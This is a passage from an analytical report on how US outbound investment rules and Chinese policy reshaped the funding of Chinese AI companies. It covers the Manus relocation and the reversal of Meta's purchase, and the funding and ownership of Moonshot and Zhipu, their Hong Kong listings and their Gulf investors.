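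Lawyers disagreed at the time about how much the prospect of US screening mattered. In Mulrenan (2023), published in *Investment* the week Biden signed the order, Ramesh Vaidyanathan called it a key factor. Weiheng Chen, who headed the China practice of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, put more weight on investors' lack of confidence in China's recovery and on geopolitical uncertainty.

A better test would compare sectors that Washington planned to restrict with sectors it planned to leave alone. S&P Global's figures allow a crude version. US-backed funding for technology, media and telecoms fell 80 percent, from about $3.3 billion in 2022 (40 percent of the total) to $653 million in 2023. Funding for all other industries together fell only 34 percent, from about $5.0 billion to $3.3 billion. That looks like strong evidence that investors were avoiding the targeted sectors.

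But it depends almost entirely on the $2 billion apparel round. Without it, the other industries fell by 74 percent, close to the drop in technology. Removing a large deal from only one year is a little unfair, since 2022 may have had its own, and most technology and media companies work outside the sectors in Biden's order. Still, the comparison provides little evidence that the coming rule reduced investment in technology more than in other industries in 2023.

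Bain's total for dollar funds barely changed in 2025, and foreign participation in AI deals rose. If the rule itself had driven money out, the sharpest fall should have come that year. In July 2025, several Chinese managers were raising new dollar funds, largely for AI and consumer companies, according to China Daily. LightSpeed China Partners wanted at least $400 million, and Monolith Management, a backer of Moonshot, wanted at least $265 million.

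The rule may still have held American investment down. Hong Kong's stock market was recovering and AI companies could list there, so more American money might have returned without the restrictions. A lawyer quoted by S&P Global said that outbound rules constrained US-linked investment in sensitive technology in 2025. The rule probably did more to keep American investors out of the recovery than to start the retreat.

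### Manus

The rule could also lead companies to relocate, as the history of the start-up Butterfly Effect shows. The company, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. That spring, the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

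Treasury was examining Benchmark's investment in Manus by early May. The 2025 rule would cover a Chinese company making an agent for ordinary users only if the company had trained a model above the compute thresholds. Rhodium Group says Treasury "struggled" to justify its review after Manus moved its legal base to Singapore. Treasury issued its first penalty under the programme in 2026, against Amidi, so it had not fined Benchmark before then.

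Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes a complete restructuring in which the owners dissolved the original Chinese company, moved the core team and set up a new holding structure in the Cayman Islands and Singapore. The law firm places the dollar fundraising after the restructuring, while China Money Network places Benchmark's round before it. The order matters because Manus would have counted as Chinese if it was still run from Beijing when Benchmark invested.

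Morgan Lewis argues that the US rule encourages such moves. Limited partners worry about their exposure to China and press general partners, who then make restructuring a condition of investment. Their contracts may require key staff to leave China, or require the company to stop serving Chinese customers by blocking Chinese IP addresses and removing its Chinese-language version. Some contracts also make the company buy back the investor's shares if a regulator acts against it. A company that leaves under this pressure can appear in the statistics as a lost Chinese deal even though its founders still received American money.

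Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion. In April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered them to undo the deal. It was the first publicly confirmed case in which China used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a cross-border AI deal. The agency focused on where the engineers had developed the technology and gained their expertise, and how the intellectual property had left China, rather than on Manus's registration in Singapore.

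Beijing made this easier by using its security review rules, in force since 2021, instead of export controls. The rules apply to any "important information technology" that may affect national security, and they allowed Beijing to reverse a completed purchase. Export controls did not allow this, and China's list of restricted technology exports did not specifically cover AI agents or language models.

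By June the early investors HongShan, ZhenFund and Tencent planned to buy Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other original shareholders were buying the company back. Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since Meta's purchase on 29 December, and gave them until 23 August to save it, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

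The decision weakens the argument that a start-up can leave China and become safe for American investors. Morgan Lewis notes that if Beijing can still reverse a relocated company's deals, US regulators have a reason to treat the company as Chinese. An American fund could then break US rules by buying a stake and be prevented by Chinese rules from selling it. A minority investor is especially exposed because it usually lacks the control to manage either government's response.

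### Beijing's own barrier

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that China planned to stop leading technology companies, including top AI start-ups, from accepting US capital without government approval. No Chinese official confirmed this, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*. The Next Web's later article *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* names Moonshot and StepFun, another language-model developer, among the companies Beijing told not to accept US money without clearance.

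The same article describes new Chinese rules that extend the reasoning of the Manus case to other cross-border deals. Regulators can now review a sale because the technology, intellectual property or key staff came from China, even when the company is registered elsewhere. Moonshot and StepFun were considering moving their legal base to the mainland, partly because offshore registration no longer offers much protection and partly because listing at home might be easier.

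An American who wants to invest in Moonshot may therefore need to satisfy both governments. PitchBook's series stops on 12 April 2026, so it provides almost no evidence about the effect of the reported Chinese approval requirement. Until 2026, a researcher could compare American investors with Europeans or Singaporeans, who faced the same Chinese economy but not the US rule. Later figures will be harder to interpret because the Chinese requirement also applies specifically to American capital, so a new gap between the two groups could come from either government's restrictions.

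## Who funds Chinese AI companies now?

Most of the money is Chinese, as it was before the retreat. Yuan funds, many backed by state money, invest in the largest number of companies. Big technology companies have joined many of the largest private rounds. Since January 2026, leading developers have raised billions of dollars on Hong Kong's stock exchange. Gulf investors have joined a few well-known deals.

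### Yuan funds and the state

Yuan funds were well ahead of dollar funds before Washington restricted investment. In the first quarter of 2023, they accounted for 78.6 percent of the money invested across all industries and 94.8 percent of the deals (Xu, 2023, *Sequoia Embraces China VC Localization Trend With Business Split, Industry Insiders Say*). A financial adviser told Xu that most start-ups with innovative technology preferred government funding, which made it hard for dollar funds to invest in them.

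Before 2018, government-linked investors joined fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year. In 2025 they joined more than 140, by Tng and George's count. That number is hard to convert into a market share. The same count shows venture firms in more than 1,200 deals that year, although there were only 1,013 in total, so PitchBook probably counted some deals once for each investor. The count also excludes state money that reaches start-ups through private managers. State investors are most prominent in chips, while ordinary venture firms still do most software deals.

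The central government has announced much larger sums. A national AI fund started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Two months later, officials announced a venture fund meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years, mostly from local governments and private investors, for AI and other advanced technology. Shanghai had set up a 22.5 billion yuan ($3 billion) AI fund in 2024. These are announced sizes, and little of the money can have reached start-ups by the end of 2025, because all venture deals in Chinese AI that year totaled $10.5 billion.

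Even city districts run investment funds. The Nantong government's *Baoyue Lake FoF celebrates IPO milestone* (2026) reports the first stock market listing from the portfolio of a two-year-old fund of funds in the city's Chongchuan district. The company was Zhipu, which is based in Beijing.

Start-ups that take yuan usually accept different terms from those that take dollars. Yuan funds often last five to seven years, while dollar funds last about ten. Tng and George found that the median Chinese AI company that exited in 2025 had taken nearly 10 years to do so. A yuan fund may therefore have to wind up before its companies can list.

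Local governments that put money into a fund commonly want some of it invested locally. If a city commits 100 million yuan and asks for 1.5 times that amount in local investment, the fund's manager has to find 150 million yuan of deals in the city or persuade companies from elsewhere to open offices there. In January 2025, China's State Council encouraged local governments to lower or drop these ratios.

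Buyback clauses can make founders personally liable. Suppose a fund buys shares for 50 million yuan on condition that the company lists within five years. If it doesn't, the company, and sometimes the founder personally, may have to buy the shares back with interest. At 8 percent simple interest a year, they would owe 70 million yuan after five years. Dollar funds use such clauses too, but usually limit the claim to the company, so a founder whose start-up fails can start another without owing the fund money. Managers of state funds have an extra reason to enforce the clauses, because they may be held responsible for losing public money.

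Some newer funds are meant to invest for the longer term. In June 2026 the memory chipmaker CXMT, Alibaba and others registered a 3.91 billion yuan ($577 million) fund for research that ordinary venture investors tend to avoid, according to *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026). A CXMT subsidiary holds 30 percent of the fund, a fund backed by Shanghai's state capital holds 20 percent and an Alibaba affiliate holds about 10 percent. Such money is hard to classify as either state or corporate.

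### Technology companies and Moonshot

Alibaba has stakes in Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, three competing developers of language models. Tencent and the delivery company Meituan have both invested in Moonshot and Zhipu. Alibaba and Tencent also build their own models and rent out computing capacity, so the same company can be a start-up's shareholder, supplier and rival.

Moonshot has relied heavily on investors like these. Alibaba disclosed that by the end of March 2024 it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36 percent of the company. For comparison, Sequoia Capital China had put in $30 million.

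| When | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Reported early January 2026 | $500 million | about $4–5 billion |
| Late January 2026 | $700 million | $10 billion |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | over $20 billion |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |

When Moonshot raised $500 million, its founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff that the company was in no hurry to list, according to The Star's *China's Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026). The company's valuation in that round is an estimate. By June it was seeking money at a $30 billion valuation, which Dina's *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (2026) describes as a sevenfold rise and TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) as a sixfold one.

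Meituan's venture arm led Moonshot AI's May round with $200 million, a tenth of the total. An investment firm owned by the state-owned phone company China Mobile also took part, as did CPE, formerly CITIC Private Equity, according to The Standard's *China AI startup Moonshot AI hits US$20 bln valuation*. Moonshot first aimed to raise $1 billion to $2 billion in its next round, but it raised $3.5 billion after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) describes another round in August.

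The amounts in the table add up to $7.7 billion. But China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports a total of just over $5.5 billion, so some of the reported rounds may overlap or include money investors had promised but not yet paid.

Foreign funds also face more difficulty owning shares in Moonshot. In May the company told shareholders that it would dismantle its offshore holding structure, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). New Chinese rules prompted the change, Osawa reports in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. A dollar fund that owned shares in the offshore company would have to hold its stake in a mainland company instead, where Chinese ownership and currency rules apply directly.

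### Who owns Zhipu

Zhipu drew on more local governments than Moonshot did. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019, and its early backers included Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Meituan and the state's National Social Security Fund, according to Zawya's *Aramco Ventures unit invests in $400mln funding round of China's Zhipu AI*. It raised $400 million in spring 2024 at a valuation of about $3 billion. It later raised $411 million, according to Caproasia's *China Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI Raised $411 Million*. By July 2025 it had raised another $140 million, for a total of $1.5 billion since its founding, according to Caproasia's *China Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI Raised $140 Million*.

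When Zhipu (registered as Knowledge Atlas Technology) listed in January 2026, its *發售價及配發結果公告* (2026) disclosed its shareholders' stakes. The table shows the founders' group and a selection of the outside investors.

| Shareholder | Kind of investor | Stake after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff shareholding vehicles | Insiders | 30.2% |
| Legend Capital's funds, one of them with social security money | Chinese venture firm | 6.2% |
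| Meituan | Technology company | 3.9% |
| Qiming | Chinese venture firm | 2.3% |
| Zhongguancun Science City | Local state investor, Beijing | 1.9% |
| Zhuhai Huafa | Local state investor, Zhuhai | 1.9% |
| Tencent | Technology company | 1.6% |
| Hangzhou city fund | Local state investor, Hangzhou | 1.3% |
| Prosperity7 | Saudi Aramco's venture fund | 1.1% |

The three local state investors in the table come from different parts of China and together own about 5 percent, nearly as much as Meituan and Tencent combined. No outside investor owns as much as a tenth of the company. HongShan is also an investor, according to Caproasia.

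### Hong Kong's stock market

Zhipu was one of four AI companies that listed in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026, raising $2.4 billion in total. The chip designer Biren raised $792 million, MiniMax $619 million, Zhipu $559 million and Iluvatar CoreX, another chip designer, $473 million. Tng and George give three reasons for the timing: Hong Kong had simplified approvals for technology companies, political pressure had steered Chinese companies away from New York, and an index of Chinese shares had risen more than 50 percent from its 2024 low.

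Eleven cornerstone investors, which had committed in advance, took 69 percent of Zhipu's share offering, and about a third of all the shares went to investors linked to existing shareholders. Ordinary investors in Hong Kong applied for 1,159 times the number of shares first set aside for them.

Zhipu offered the shares only to people who were not US persons, citing the 2025 rule's definition of the term. The Commerce Department had put Zhipu on its Entity List a year earlier, so an American who bought a private stake would probably have broken the rule. Once the shares were trading, the exception for publicly traded shares allowed Americans to buy them, but an American who did so in January paid another shareholder rather than Zhipu.

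That changed in July, when Zhipu arranged to sell up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, nearly 14 times the January price. The sale was worth up to HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), more than twice what Zhipu had raised from private investors in its first six years. It was open to large American institutions, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). Demand exceeded the number of shares on offer, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion*. Zhipu named no buyers when it announced the sale, but American investors may have put money directly into a company that US venture funds could not back privately.

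So far the listing has been more useful to Zhipu than to its early backers, because Chinese law bars everyone who held shares before the listing from selling until 7 January 2027. Just over half of the company's shares were unlisted in January, and their owners would also have to convert them before selling in Hong Kong. Zhuhai Huafa, for example, had converted only 30 percent of its stake. The early investors have large gains on paper, but they can't yet return the money to their limited partners or invest it in new start-ups.

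### Gulf investors

In May 2024, Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, joined Zhipu's $400 million funding round. Bloomberg Law's *Saudi Fund Joins $400 Million Financing for China AI Firm Zhipu* (2024) calls Prosperity7 the first known foreign firm to back a major Chinese developer of generative AI. The fund was a minority investor, although the headline of Firstpost's *Saudi Aramco-owned Prosperity7 venture capital invests $400 mn in Chinese AI firm* (2024) attributes the whole round to it.

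Prosperity7 held about 1.2 percent of Zhipu just before the listing, according to the listing documents. At the 2024 valuation of $3 billion, that stake would have cost about $37 million. Later rounds probably diluted the stake, so Prosperity7 may have paid somewhat more, but it almost certainly paid tens of millions of dollars. At the July 2026 sale price, the same shares were worth about $1 billion.

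The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, put $65 million into MiniMax's listing, according to MEXC's *Adia backs IPO of Chinese AI startup MiniMax* (2025). That was about a tenth of the offering. Aramco's Prosperity7 led a $73 million round in the robotics start-up Spirit AI, alongside Zhuhai Huafa and the venture arm of the state-owned China Merchants Group, according to DealStreetAsia's *Aramco's Prosperity7 leads $73m financing in China's Spirit AI*.

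Even if Prosperity7 had supplied all the money for Spirit AI, these three investments would probably total less than $200 million, much too little to replace American capital. Other foreign investors also bought into MiniMax's listing. The cornerstone investors, who together committed about $350 million, included South Korea's Mirae Asset, according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax's IPO* (2026). The Edge Singapore reported that Singapore's sovereign fund GIC and the British firm Baillie Gifford bought shares too.

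Some Gulf money is harder to see because sovereign funds can also invest as limited partners. Dollar funds were already turning to Middle Eastern investors in 2023, a source at a large fund told Xu. If a Gulf fund replaced an American endowment in a Chinese manager's next dollar fund, it would not appear in any of these deals.

The Gulf states also have reasons to limit their investment in Chinese AI, since they want American chips and American partners for their own AI industries. Abu Dhabi's main AI company, G42, said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments, and that April Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in it. But Saudi Arabia also had a reason to back Zhipu. A person close to Prosperity7 said the Saudis did not want Silicon Valley to dominate the industry, according to the Financial Times report summarised by Asia Financial. American pressure did not stop either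 Gulf investor from buying a stake, but it may help explain why the stakes were small.

### Is the new money as useful?

Chinese investors and the stock market have supplied the leading developers with plenty of cash. Moonshot's July round alone equaled a third of the value of all venture deals in Chinese AI in 2025.

Younger companies have had a harder time raising money. By Tng and George's count, early-stage AI deals fell 68 percent, from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, compared with 55 percent for AI deals overall. American venture firms often invested at this stage, though the slump in China's economy and stock markets also hurt early-stage funding. A founder with an untested idea needs an investor willing to wait and to lose the money, so a yuan fund with a short life and a buyback clause is a poor substitute for American venture capital.

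Treasury and the House committee both thought that American investors' contacts and reputation mattered as well as their money. But many of the people who had those contacts are still at work. HongShan, formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm, has the same leadership as before. Alibaba can also offer a start-up customers and computing capacity that an American venture firm could not.

Moonshot has also made American contacts of its own. It chose Goldman Sachs as one of the banks for its Hong Kong listing and was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over sharing revenue if they hosted Kimi K3, according to China Money Network. But these talks followed the success of K3. A well-known American backer would have been most useful earlier, when few people outside China had heard of the company, so Moonshot's experience is weak evidence that introductions from American investors no longer matter.

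Moonshot seems to be limited more by access to chips than by money. Demand for its K3 model strained its computing capacity even though investors had just offered it more money than it asked for. A White House official accused the company of training K3 on Nvidia chips that US rules keep from China, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If the accusation is right, Moonshot had enough money to train a leading model but still needed American hardware.

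These companies spend much of their money on computing, so their problems with money and chips are partly linked. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan (about $330 million) in the first half of 2025, largely because of development costs such as computing, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). By the end of June 2026 it had spent over 93 percent of the money from its January listing. It planned to use part of the money from the July sale to buy or rent more computing capacity and to repay loans for computing capacity.

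At that rate of spending, the companies depend on investors' continued enthusiasm. Moonshot's July valuation was more than 100 times its annual recurring revenue in June. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* that by September the company was considering a second listing in Shanghai, partly because it needed cash and partly because so many companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong. If share prices fell sharply, Chinese developers might miss American venture capital much more than they did in 2026.
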